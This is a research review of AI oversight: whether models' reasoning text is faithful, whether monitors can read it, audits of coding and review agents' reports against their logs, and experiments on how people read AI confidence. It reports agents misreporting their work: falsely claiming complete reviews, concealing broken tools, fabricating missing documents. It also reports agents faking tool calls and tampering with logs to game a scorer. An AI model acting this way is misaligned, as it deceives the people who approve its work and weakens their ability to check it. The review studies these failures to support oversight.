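Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning drove its answer by altering the reasoning text and seeing whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the answers varied a great deal by task. If a mistake in one step changes the answer, that step presumably mattered. An unchanged answer may mean that the step played no part in the original answer, or that the model worked out the answer again from the question.

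*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) identifies a problem with this method. Worked solutions to school mathematics problems often end with a line such as "The answer is 24". When Garcia corrupted the last third of such solutions, the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model fell by 76 percentage points. When Garcia first removed just the answer line, the same kind of corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points. The final steps had seemed important mostly because the model was copying the stated answer.

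Garcia also kept the reasoning correct and put a wrong answer in the last line. Models with about 7 billion parameters then got nearly every question wrong, while one with 32 billion followed the wrong answer only about 1% of the time. The problem therefore mainly affects studies of small models. The results of those studies may reflect where the answer was printed rather than which steps produced it.

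These experiments test how a model uses a finished text, which can differ from how it writes one. Garcia found that the models settled on an answer early in their writing in fewer than 5% of cases. Boppana and colleagues, cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), found that models often keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. The two studies used different methods, and neither shows how often reasoning text is just for show in general.

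Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure faithfulness without planting a hint. They first work out which earlier steps each step needs in order to make sense. Then they measure how much the model's prediction of a step relies on those earlier steps, and how much it relies on the rest of the preceding text. If D₂ is the reliance on steps that the text presents as support and D₁ is the reliance on everything else before it, the unfaithful share is

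D₁ / (D₁ + D₂).

The unfaithful share is the percentage of the model's reliance that falls outside the stated support. On mathematics and multi-step factual questions, this share tended to be higher when the model's predictions were more uncertain, but it had little consistent relation to whether the answer was correct. So an overseer can't infer from a correct answer that the stated reasoning produced it.

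This measure detects undisclosed links between parts of the reasoning. It wouldn't replace the hint test, which detects undisclosed influences from outside the reasoning. The measure treats the whole question as known at every step, so it doesn't count a hint in the question as hidden support.

### When a model needs to write its reasoning down

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in August 2025 that reasoning text stays informative when the model needs the text to do the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* attributes the same conclusion to Emmons and colleagues. If the hint is a professor's answer, a model can adopt it without writing out any reasoning. But if the hint is a cipher that takes ten steps to decode, and the model can decode it only by writing the steps down, anyone who reads the text will see them.

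A low score on simple hints therefore doesn't imply that a model could hide a complicated plan. This is more reassuring for people who monitor models for sabotage than for people who ask them for advice, because a model can flatter a user's opinion or defer to a supposed expert without working through any steps.

The range of tasks that require written reasoning is also shrinking. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks without reasoning text than earlier models could. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks such a model can complete this way may be about ten times as long as before. METR's argument still applies, but only to tasks beyond that limit.

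Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what its reasoning text contains. Anthropic treats this ability, together with the model's skill at covert side tasks, as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Calling the evidence weak seems right, because being able to shape the text when instructed doesn't show that the model does so in ordinary use.

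### Reasoning text that is hard to read

Faithful reasoning is of little use to an overseer who can't follow it. Developers often reward reasoning models only for the final answer, which puts no direct pressure on the models to keep their reasoning readable. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early model trained this way, mixed languages in its reasoning and was often hard to read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a milder version of the problem in Mythos 5, whose reasoning was somewhat denser and harder to interpret.

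Even when every sentence of a model's reasoning is readable, the wording can also obscure what the model did. In one OpenAI test, models faced coding tasks that they couldn't complete within the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning tended to describe its workaround as bypassing the constraint. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary modularisation, which means splitting code into separate parts. OpenAI considers this wording more ambiguous, but not necessarily an attempt to conceal anything.

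If an overseer misses the point of such a text, whether that counts as a reading error depends on the intended reader. An experienced programmer with the code at hand might recognise the workaround, but a manager probably wouldn't, and in the manager's case the fault lies in the message.

Long reasoning is also hard to check. In Young's tests, the median reasoning text for a multiple-choice question ranged from 827 tokens (about 620 words) for one model to 3,818 tokens (nearly 3,000 words) for another. Even someone who reads all 3,000 words carefully may not be able to tell which steps affected the answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had found that unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer, but Young found no consistent relation across the 12 models, so an overseer can't use length as a warning sign.

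Reading more text doesn't always help AI monitors either, even though they don't tire. Gema and colleagues asked two other models to detect when an answer had followed the user's preference, with and without access to the reasoning text. For the newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the reasoning text made a detectable difference only when the preference came in the user's message. When the preference came through a tool, the reasoning text seems to have added little to what the monitor could get from the rest of the transcript.

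### What the user sees

Many overseers never see the reasoning text. To estimate what they miss, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for hint-related words separately in the reasoning and in the final answer. Across 10,506 cases where a model gave the hinted answer, such words appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases, only in the reasoning in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who read only the answers would therefore have found a sign of the hint in about a third of cases, compared with 88% for someone who read both texts.

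Models differed widely in how often their reasoning contained hint-related words but their answers did not. This happened in 93% of cases for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, none of whose 819 answers contained such words, and in 19.6% of cases for Qwen3.5-27B.

The true gap may be smaller than the measured one. The search terms included everyday words such as "source" and "evaluation", which are more likely to appear by chance in a long reasoning text than in a short answer. The prompt also asked the models to select exactly one answer, which gave them little reason to explain how they reached it. A brief answer to a multiple-choice question is therefore weak evidence for Young's description of the models as suppressing what they know. Whatever the reason for the omission, a person who reads only the answer still doesn't get the information.

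Some products show a summary of the reasoning text, which should preserve more than the answer alone. As an illustration, if a summary kept the hint in half of the cases where only the reasoning contained it, a reader would see some sign of the hint in about 61% of all cases, though the real figure would depend on the summariser. A summary can make dense reasoning easier to follow, but it can also omit information, so an overseer who finds no mention of a hint can't tell whether the model or the summariser left it out.

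Even professional testers sometimes lack access to a model's full reasoning text. Apollo Research examined GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI before its release and compared how often it and GPT-5.5 expressed awareness of being tested. Apollo had to use GPT-5.5 because it had no access to the reasoning text of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Would a person have been misled?

A hint test can't settle this, partly because the hint is usually in the question. A user who wrote that a professor favours B already knows about the professor, and may discount the answer even if the reasoning text doesn't mention the hint. Leaving the hint out of the reasoning text does more harm if the hint was in a document that only the agent opened.

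The harm also depends on what else the overseer knows. In the example at the start, the first model followed a wrong hint without mentioning it on 120 of 1,000 questions. An overseer who knows the subject well might recognise 100 of those answers as wrong and so accept at most 20. One who knows nothing about it might accept all 120. The faithfulness score is 60% in both cases. Even when the model mentions the hint, an overseer may still accept a wrong answer, because she may overlook one sentence in a long text or trust the professor as much as the model did.

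These scores also do not show how often oversight fails in practice. Researchers plant a misleading hint in every test question, whereas in ordinary work some hints are right, many questions contain none, and nobody has measured how common each case is. The scores measure whether a model discloses an influence once it has been swayed. The harm from a missing disclosure depends on how often models are swayed and on what the reader would have done with the information.

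## Audits of agents' reports against records of their work

Reports are easier to check than explanations. When an agent works with tools, software logs the commands it runs and the files it opens. An auditor can compare a claim such as "I read every file" with the list of files the agent opened. If the two conflict, the claim is false, regardless of why the agent made it or how good the finished work is.

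Auditors still have to decide whether to count omissions, such as when an agent skips half the files and doesn't mention it but writes nothing false. They also have to decide how to treat claims that a log can't settle. A log may show only that the agent changed a file and ran some tests, which doesn't establish that "the fix works for all customers." Researchers have made these choices differently, which is one reason their rates differ.

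### OverclaimBench

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) audited one simple kind of claim, which was how much of the material the agent had read. Their September 2026 test, OverclaimBench, gives an agent five review tasks. Three concern code: a security audit of a billing service, a review of cloud-infrastructure settings, and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release. The other two concern documents: a collection of 240 mathematical proofs and a software team's backlog of 519 files. The agent must write a one-page brief and state how it scoped its review.

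The jobs were long but possible, since every tool worked and each collection fitted within the context window of all eight commercial models. Four open-weight models were also tested. Each of the twelve models did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code jobs, which left 1,140 runs.

The researchers counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to that file appeared in the output of the agent's tools, for instance in a search result. Seeing the file's name didn't count. An agent could therefore get credit for all 240 proofs by seeing one such line from each. Even under this lenient rule, agents left at least one file entirely unread in 774 runs (67.9%). They read every line in only 19.3% of runs.

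Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each of those 774 reports with the list of files the agent had touched. In 52.8% of the reports, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose that its review was incomplete. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading, a total of 80.4%. In the remaining 19.6%, the agent admitted that its review was incomplete.

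Some of the false claims were extreme. In one run Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported having read all 240 in full. Nobody could have discovered from the reports that such explicit claims were false, so an overseer who believed them had not misread anything. The silent cases could be more subtle. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, which was true, but it had opened only 136 of them. A careful reader might notice that compiling a module is different from reading it. An overseer who took this sentence for a full review would have come close to misreading it, though the agent had also failed to answer a direct question about the scope of its review.

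Models also differed in how they misled. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 9.8% of the runs where it left files unread, but kept silent about the unread files in 65.9%. Claude Opus 5 never kept silent, but made an explicit false claim in 59.0% of its incomplete runs. Grok would rank far ahead of Opus if only false statements were counted, but Opus would rank best of the twelve models if silence were counted too.

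The classifications were fairly stable. Smyth and colleagues had the same model judge each incomplete run eight times, and it gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of those runs. Most disagreements were over whether a report had made a false claim or just failed to mention the gap. But this consistency doesn't show that a human judge would agree with the model.

The rates also aren't estimates for ordinary work. The researchers chose large, scattered collections of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they designed the jobs mostly by trying them on Claude Opus. The test does show that current agents will often skip part of a feasible job and conceal the omission, even when no one has broken a tool or encouraged them to lie.

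### What the unread files contained

To test whether agents that falsely claimed completeness had skipped important files, the researchers had planted one to four defects in each job, such as code that stored full payment-card numbers or a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Before the runs, they listed every line an agent would need in order to spot each defect. They also confirmed that a model shown only the relevant files reported the defect, and stopped reporting it once they removed it.

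| What the agent did | Runs | Share of planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |
| Left files unread and didn't disclose it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file. The misses came from incomplete reading, not from the false claim itself, since agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had read all the evidence and 1.8% of the others. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed defects at an even higher rate, partly because many of them were working on the proofs, where defects were hard to spot.

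When a report falsely claims that a review was complete, an overseer has no more reason to recheck that review than one that was complete. Of the 1,702 planted defects that agents missed, 993 were in reviews whose reports concealed that they were incomplete. An overseer can also misread a true claim of completeness as proof that no defects remain, but agents that had touched every file still missed about a third of the defects.

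Whether approving a false report is also a checking error depends on what the overseer can access. A short program can use an agent's log to list the files the agent opened. An overseer who has the log and is about to release a payments service should probably run that program, but one who receives only the brief can't.

### Handing the reading to subagents

Some agents can delegate parts of a job to subagents, which are separate model sessions that do the work and send back their findings. Smyth and colleagues tested whether this helps in another 1,200 runs with six of the models, requiring delegation in half the runs and forbidding it in the other half.

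Delegation improved the reviews, raising the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3% and the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading also rose, from 80.7% to 93.8%.

Even so, the number of misleading reviews fell from 276 to 183 with delegation, because only 195 of the 600 delegated reviews were incomplete, compared with 342 of the 600 others. But admissions of incomplete work also fell, from 66 to 12, so a company that requires delegation would get very few warnings. Admissions may have fallen because the main agent lacks information about what its subagents skipped. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

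### Reports from real coding sessions

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measured how common false claims are in practice, which a test built to provoke them can't show. For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, they took a random sample from SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions that developers had agreed to make public. They compared the claims in one report per session with the log up to that point. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

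The researchers' standard was broader than OverclaimBench's. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it clearly went beyond what the records could support. A missing test alone didn't make a claim unfaithful. When the records couldn't settle a claim, the researchers left it unresolved but kept the report in the total, so the true share may be higher than 37%. But a long report that is accurate except for one wrong number counts toward the 37%.

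To classify agents' false claims, Yang and colleagues used a different set of cases, in which a developer had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories, and a few fit more than one.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent wrote "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository, so the request awaiting approval hadn't changed |
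| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending to-do files when the folder held ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one component for silence in an audio player without any test that singled it out |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent called a new fix "deployed and healthy" when the health check was of an older version |

Most of these agents had done real work. The one that wrote "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but then sent the changes to the wrong place. An overseer who checked the tests would have found them passing but would not have learned whether the changes had arrived. Reviewing the evidence an agent offers is therefore a weaker check than looking at the result the overseer wanted. In this case, that meant opening the request and seeing that it still showed conflicts.

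On average, fixing such a problem took 4.3 further messages from the developer and 12.71 minutes of recorded model and tool time. A few long cases raise these averages, and the medians were three messages and 5.57 minutes. The burden on the developer is hard to infer from either figure. The minutes exclude the time developers spent reading and thinking, but they include work the agent should have done in the first place, which would have taken time even if its report had been honest.

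Yang and colleagues also built an automated checker, FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the claims in a report and look for support in the log, guided by the four categories. They tested it on 2,356 claims from the random sample. The published percentages work out to 484 unfaithful claims, about one in five, of which FaithDetector caught 421 while raising 42 false alarms. When the researchers gave the same model the same material and only asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 289 and raised 78 false alarms. FaithDetector scored 93.06% on macro-F1, which weights performance on faithful and unfaithful claims equally, compared with 80.42% for the simpler method.

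In one case, FaithDetector correctly flagged a report of "infinite scroll" on a page where users had to press a button to load more. In another, it raised a false alarm about a file that an installation command routinely creates, because the agent had never confirmed that the file was there. These results suggest that the log usually contains enough evidence to expose a false claim, at least for a model that searches it thoroughly. However, the researchers supplied the correct labels themselves and may have missed some of the same errors as the detector. They also didn't test whether its warnings help developers make better decisions.

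### False reports that nobody challenged

In a larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions for places where a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. They found 16,118 such episodes. In 22.58% of them, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by announcing success too early.

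This percentage is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how many reports were false. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses cases where a developer believes a false report, or notices the problem and fixes the code without mentioning it in the conversation.

Because developers don't object to every false report, a drop in objections can look like an improvement when the problem is getting worse. For example, agents might write 1,000 reports, of which 370 contain a false claim and 100 draw objections. If the agents' false claims then become more convincing, developers might object to only 50, even though just as many reports are false and fewer people notice.

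A rough comparison suggests that many false claims go unchallenged. Tang and colleagues' figures imply about 3,640 complaints about misreporting, or fewer than 18 for every 100 sessions, and a session can contain several reports. Yang and colleagues checked only one report per session and found a false claim in 37 of every 100 reports. The two samples overlap but differ in their mix of agents and dates, so dividing one figure by the other would not give a reliable detection rate.

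Yang and colleagues' four categories have a similar bias, because they come from claims that developers challenged. Overstated success may make up so much of the total partly because it is easy to notice. A developer who tries a feature and finds it broken knows at once that the report was wrong, but may never learn that an agent gave the wrong cause for a fault it fixed.

Misreporting also made up a growing share of complaints between February 2025 and April 2026, while complaints of all kinds became less frequent per message. The growing share is only weak evidence that agents' reports got worse. When Tang and colleagues analyzed code-editor and command-line agents separately, neither group showed a statistically significant rise. Command-line sessions became more common over the period and had more misreporting to begin with, which could explain much of the overall trend.

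### Reports that admit failure

Overseers may be able to trust agents' admissions of failure more than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific papers, and compared 61 final reports with the builders' logs, files and feedback. The record contradicted nine of the 40 reports in which the builder claimed to have completed the work, and none of the 21 in which it admitted partial completion or failure.

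GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that the final version of its program produced the required results on both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. Qwen3.6 said a research agent was complete and validated, and that all its citations were in order. One round earlier, a judge had given the agent 5 out of 100 on both practice cases and found no matching citations.

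The researchers counted a report as unsupported only if the record contradicted it, not if it was merely doubtful. Even so, the record contradicted almost a quarter of the claims of completion. It contradicted none of the 21 admissions, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the record would contradict 13% of admissions in the long run, a sample of 21 would still contain no contradictions about one time in twenty.

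An overseer can reasonably believe an admission of failure more readily than a claim of success. This helps her only when the agent makes an admission, and in OverclaimBench four out of five incomplete reviews came without one. Even a true admission may leave out other gaps. The agents that the builders produced also gave unreliable reports about themselves. Of the 33 working deliveries from attempts to add features to an existing agent, 13 were agents that reported outcomes their own logs or files contradicted.

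### Broken tools and missing files

An agent that skips files may have lost track of what it has read. That excuse is weaker when a tool returns an error message. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave eleven models 200 tasks that they couldn't complete as instructed, because a tool was broken or missing or because a file was absent or irrelevant. They call the resulting behaviour upward deception, after the way that employees hide bad news from their superiors. If g is the user's goal, τ the full record of what the agent did and R its final report, upward deception occurs when

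Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g),

where Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In other words, the task looks successful from the report but the record shows that it failed.

This design avoids much of the work of reading logs, because the researchers know in advance that an honest agent has to report a problem. In the simplest tasks, the agent had to answer questions about an attached file with its file-reading tools disabled. According to Guo, Liu and colleagues' 2026 conference slides, the models failed to report this in 62.5% of cases on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. When the requested file was unreadable but one with a similar name was available, they used that one without saying so in 53.6% of cases. When asked to download and analyse a document that didn't exist, they wrote and saved a fake version in 45.0% of cases. GPT-5 never did this, but it concealed the broken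 reading tool in 62.5% of cases, so an agent's honesty about one kind of failure is weak evidence of how it will report another.

Part of the problem was the design of the tasks. Some required the answer in a fixed format, such as multiple choice, which leaves little room to mention that a file wouldn't open. Without that requirement, the rate at which DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus concealed the failure fell from 87.5% to 47.5%. A dedicated tool for reporting failure reduced concealment from 92.5% to 25.0% when the file reader was broken, but only from 90.0% to 67.5% when the file was readable but irrelevant. A company that lets its agents return only a finished answer is therefore responsible for some of the false reports it gets, but not all, because models often concealed failures even when they had an easy way to report them.

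### Summaries that leave out a study's limits

Auditors can check a summary the same way, by comparing it with the original document instead of a log. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific papers and abstracts, looking for wording that made a result broader. A summary might replace "60% of the patients in this trial improved" with "the treatment helps patients", put a past result into the present tense, or turn a finding into a recommendation.

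Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion of this kind, but 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them did. When the researchers told ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. Claude models' summaries of abstracts weren't significantly broader than the originals. For full medical articles, the researchers also compared models' summaries with those written by experts for a medical journal's digest. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high when a model had written it.

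These figures measure changes in wording, some of which are harmless. A summary can put a well-established result in the present tense without misleading anyone, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't assess whether the evidence justified the broader version. But someone who reads only the summary can't recover a limit it leaves out. If she then applies a result to patients the trial never covered, the error is mostly due to the summary.

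The models in that study date from March 2025 or earlier, and newer work covers the question only indirectly. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5 preferred to present scientific results in unquantified statements, such as "children like sweets", whereas people clearly disfavoured them. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that one model usually judged a paper's main result to be stronger from the abstract than from the discussion. Some of the excess confidence in AI summaries may therefore come from the scientists who write the abstracts.

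### Why agents misreport their work

Many researchers suspect that training rewards agents for appearing to succeed. Developers train agents partly by scoring their finished attempts. If the scorer can't tell whether all the work was done, an agent that admits a gap will tend to score lower than one that claims to have finished, so agents learn to claim they finished. This is a practical version of the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, where a system learns to give the answers that people will mark as correct. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI gave this explanation for false claims by an earlier model, o3. OpenAI then trained models to admit failure on impossible tasks, but the later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

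Smyth and colleagues also suggest a variant that doesn't require mistaken scores. If the training tasks were easy enough, agents would always have done what they reported, so training would not have taught them to distinguish doing a job from reporting it done. The difference would show up only later, on longer and more tedious jobs.

But many false claims look like ordinary mistakes. The agent that reported 14 to-do files had miscounted, perhaps by adding the new ones to the wrong starting number. Another agent in Yang and colleagues' cases filtered a code checker's output down to one line, "No fixes applied", and reported that everything was clean, although that line can also appear alongside errors. In a follow-up to the proof review, Smyth and colleagues gave a model only a file with a faulty step. In some runs, the model restated the step in its correct form and then certified the proof.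 It seems to have recognised a familiar argument and described that instead of the one in the file, much as people overlook typing errors in their own writing.

The pattern of errors helps somewhat in choosing between the two explanations. All nine of the contradicted reports in AgentSWE claimed completion, whereas innocent slips should sometimes make an agent's work sound worse than it was. OverclaimBench didn't look for agents that understated their reading, so it can't add to this evidence. But it found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read almost all of it. If agents had simply lost track of files, false claims of completeness should have been most common where they had read nearly everything, since it is easy to overlook two files out of 240. More capable models within a family also misled about as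 often as weaker ones when their reviews were incomplete.

So ordinary error probably accounts for many wrong counts and faulty explanations, but it does not adequately explain the false claims of complete coverage. Something biases agents towards reporting success, most likely the rewards used in training. The text that models learn from could also contribute, since people mostly write up a job after they have finished it. Testing these explanations would require varying how a model is trained, which none of these audits did.

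Misreporting doesn't require any intention to mislead. OverclaimBench and the upward-deception tests both define it by comparing the report with the record, and Guo, Liu and colleagues say their definition doesn't assume a malicious policy, despite the name. They do argue that agents often recognise a failure in their logs before inventing a substitute. Recognising the failure shows that the agent had the information it needed for an honest report, which is enough to make the omission a message error. It doesn't show that the agent was trying to create a false belief, though the immediate loss to the overseer who approves the work is the same either way.

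Intent would matter more for the audits themselves, because they rely on the log being accurate. An agent that makes careless claims leaves the evidence against them in the log, but one trying to pass inspection might alter that evidence. METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. According to Smyth and colleagues, some of the agents expected the scorer to inspect their logs and tried out ways of tampering with them, and METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. Auditors therefore need a log that the agent can't write to.

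## Experiments on how people read AI answers and expressions of confidence

Audits leave open whether anyone would have believed a false report, which experiments on readers can test.

### Teachers correcting a wrong grade

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. A checklist marked each of the exercise's five parts as right or wrong, so the teachers had all the information they needed to see that the grade was wrong. Some teachers saw an exercise with four parts right, which deserved an 8, so the proposed grade was too harsh. The others saw one with only one part right, which deserved a 2, so the grade was too lenient. About half of each group read that a colleague had proposed the grade, and the rest read that an AI system had. The teachers then entered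 the grade they thought the work deserved.

When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up about 1.4 points away from the fair grade on average, compared with about 1.6 points for those who thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for teachers' age, experience and other characteristics, Goulas et al. estimated the difference at 0.30 points, which is 22% of the average gap among teachers who thought the grade came from a colleague. For lenient grades, the average gaps were 1.9 points for the colleague and 1.8 for the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

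The 22% figure overstates the importance of the AI label. The original error was 3 points, and teachers' grades were still off by 46% of that when they attributed the error to a colleague and by 53% when they attributed it to an AI. Most of the uncorrected error therefore had nothing to do with AI. People tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring, and these teachers did so whether the number came from a colleague or an AI. Sympathy can't explain why they left a good student's grade too low, though it might explain why some of them left a weak student's grade too high.

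The result for lenient grades is also less certain. Its margin of error is wide enough to include an effect of the AI label as large as the one for harsh grades. However, when Goulas and colleagues analysed all the teachers together, they found that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient grades.

When grades were harsh, the AI label made the most difference among humanities teachers (0.53 points), those who rated their own technological skills highly (0.49), those under 51 (0.46) and those with a postgraduate degree (0.44). The effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero among older teachers, science teachers and those with less education or technological confidence. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because the margins of error overlap for some groups, so the comparisons are a poor basis for choosing a school's overseers.

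It is unclear why the label mattered. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of its effect on harsh grades to teachers seeing the AI as more competent. But they also report that teachers rated the colleague as more able than the AI in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying that choice.

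The proposed grade was wrong, which is a message error, but teachers could have corrected it using the checklist beside it. They made a reading error by giving the wrong grade too much weight relative to the evidence in front of them. Some may not have read carefully, since no real student was affected and the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity.

### How sure people think a model is

Readers usually have to judge from the text of an AI answer how likely it is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared these judgements with the model's confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, but users normally don't see these probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, the researchers used the probability that GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 gave to its chosen option. On short trivia questions,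 they asked a version of GPT-4o whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Participants read the question with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

The researchers used two measures. Calibration error shows how far confidence is from accuracy. It sorts answers into groups by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right:

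calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. Suppose a reader is 90% confident in each of 20 answers and 60% confident in each of another 20, and 12 answers in each group are right. The error is 30 points in the first group and zero in the second, which makes 15 points overall.

The other measure, discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' own confidence scored between 75% and 78%, while participants who read the usual explanations scored 59% or 60%. The models' confidence was therefore a useful guide to which answers were doubtful, but the usual explanations conveyed very little of that information to readers.

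Participants also overestimated how often the models were right. The choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers had picked questions to cover all levels of model confidence, so some models scored lower than usual. GPT-4o got 63% of the experiment's questions right, compared with 85% of the larger set they came from, and anyone who expected its usual performance would have seemed overconfident. But the choice of questions can't be the whole explanation, because PaLM 2 was right about half the time on both sets and its readers had the largest calibration error.

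In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", whatever their actual confidence. Each came in a long version, a short version and a bare statement with no reasons. Participants' confidence rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure". It also rose with length, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones: discrimination was 54% for the long explanations and 57% for the bare statements.

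The effect of length looks like a reading error, because participants treated length as a sign of accuracy when it wasn't one. The error is understandable, because nobody had told them that length didn't indicate accuracy, and most knew too little about the subjects to judge the reasons themselves.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence, using only the ratings from the second experiment where the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, a match meant "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that.

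| Measure and model | Model's own confidence | Readers, usual explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 10.4 points | 26.4 points | 15.0 points |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 15.4 points | 29.1 points | 22.5 points |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o | 14.1 points | 16.5 points | 11.1 points |
| Discrimination, GPT-3.5 | 75.1% | 58.9% | 69.4% |
| Discrimination, PaLM 2 | 74.6% | 60.2% | 65.2% |
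| Discrimination, GPT-4o | 78.1% | 59.3% | 68.9% |

Matched wording closed 71% of the calibration gap between reader and model for GPT-3.5 and 48% for PaLM 2. For GPT-4o, readers ended up better calibrated than the model. It also closed 65% of the discrimination gap for GPT-3.5, 35% for PaLM 2 and 51% for GPT-4o.

These figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers chose the cut-off points that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, matching closed a little under 40% of each gap. That is still a substantial improvement from changing a few words, which suggests that much of the problem lay in the wording of the original explanations. Wording also accounts for some of the remaining gap, because three phrases can't convey as much as an exact probability, however carefully people read them.

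Matched wording showed participants which answers were doubtful but didn't help them choose better ones, because they knew too little about the questions. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. A warning that an answer is doubtful would be more useful to an overseer who can run a test or ask a specialist.

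### What "possible" means to a reader

Words can convey a model's confidence only if readers understand them in roughly the same way. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

Whether this range matters depends on the decision. Suppose an agent reports that a fix will "possibly" fail for older accounts. If checking is worthwhile when the chance of failure is above one in eight, as in the earlier worked example, readers who take the word to mean 17% and readers who take it to mean 89% will both check. If checking takes half as long as cleaning up after a failure, it is worthwhile only above 50%, and only the second group will check. In that case the message is at fault, because readers can't tell from the word alone which probability the agent meant.

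People also interpret the same phrase as a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one. This is sensible if the writer hasn't already considered how common the event is, but otherwise the reader counts that fact twice. The reader can't tell which is the case from the phrase alone, so it would be unfair to blame them for guessing wrong.

AI systems add another difficulty, because they may use these phrases differently from people. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled the probabilities that people attach to 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase, in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*. The values run from 0% for "impossible" through 50% for "toss-up" to 99% for "definite". The researchers then had two models use such phrases when answering questions, and tested whether the human values predicted which answers were right.

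The predictions beat chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, so reading a model's phrases in their ordinary sense gives an overseer some information. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where the predictions were worse than chance. The models also tended to use words such as "possible" when they were much less uncertain than a person using those words would be. This choice of words would make someone who read "possible" in its usual sense doubt those answers too much.

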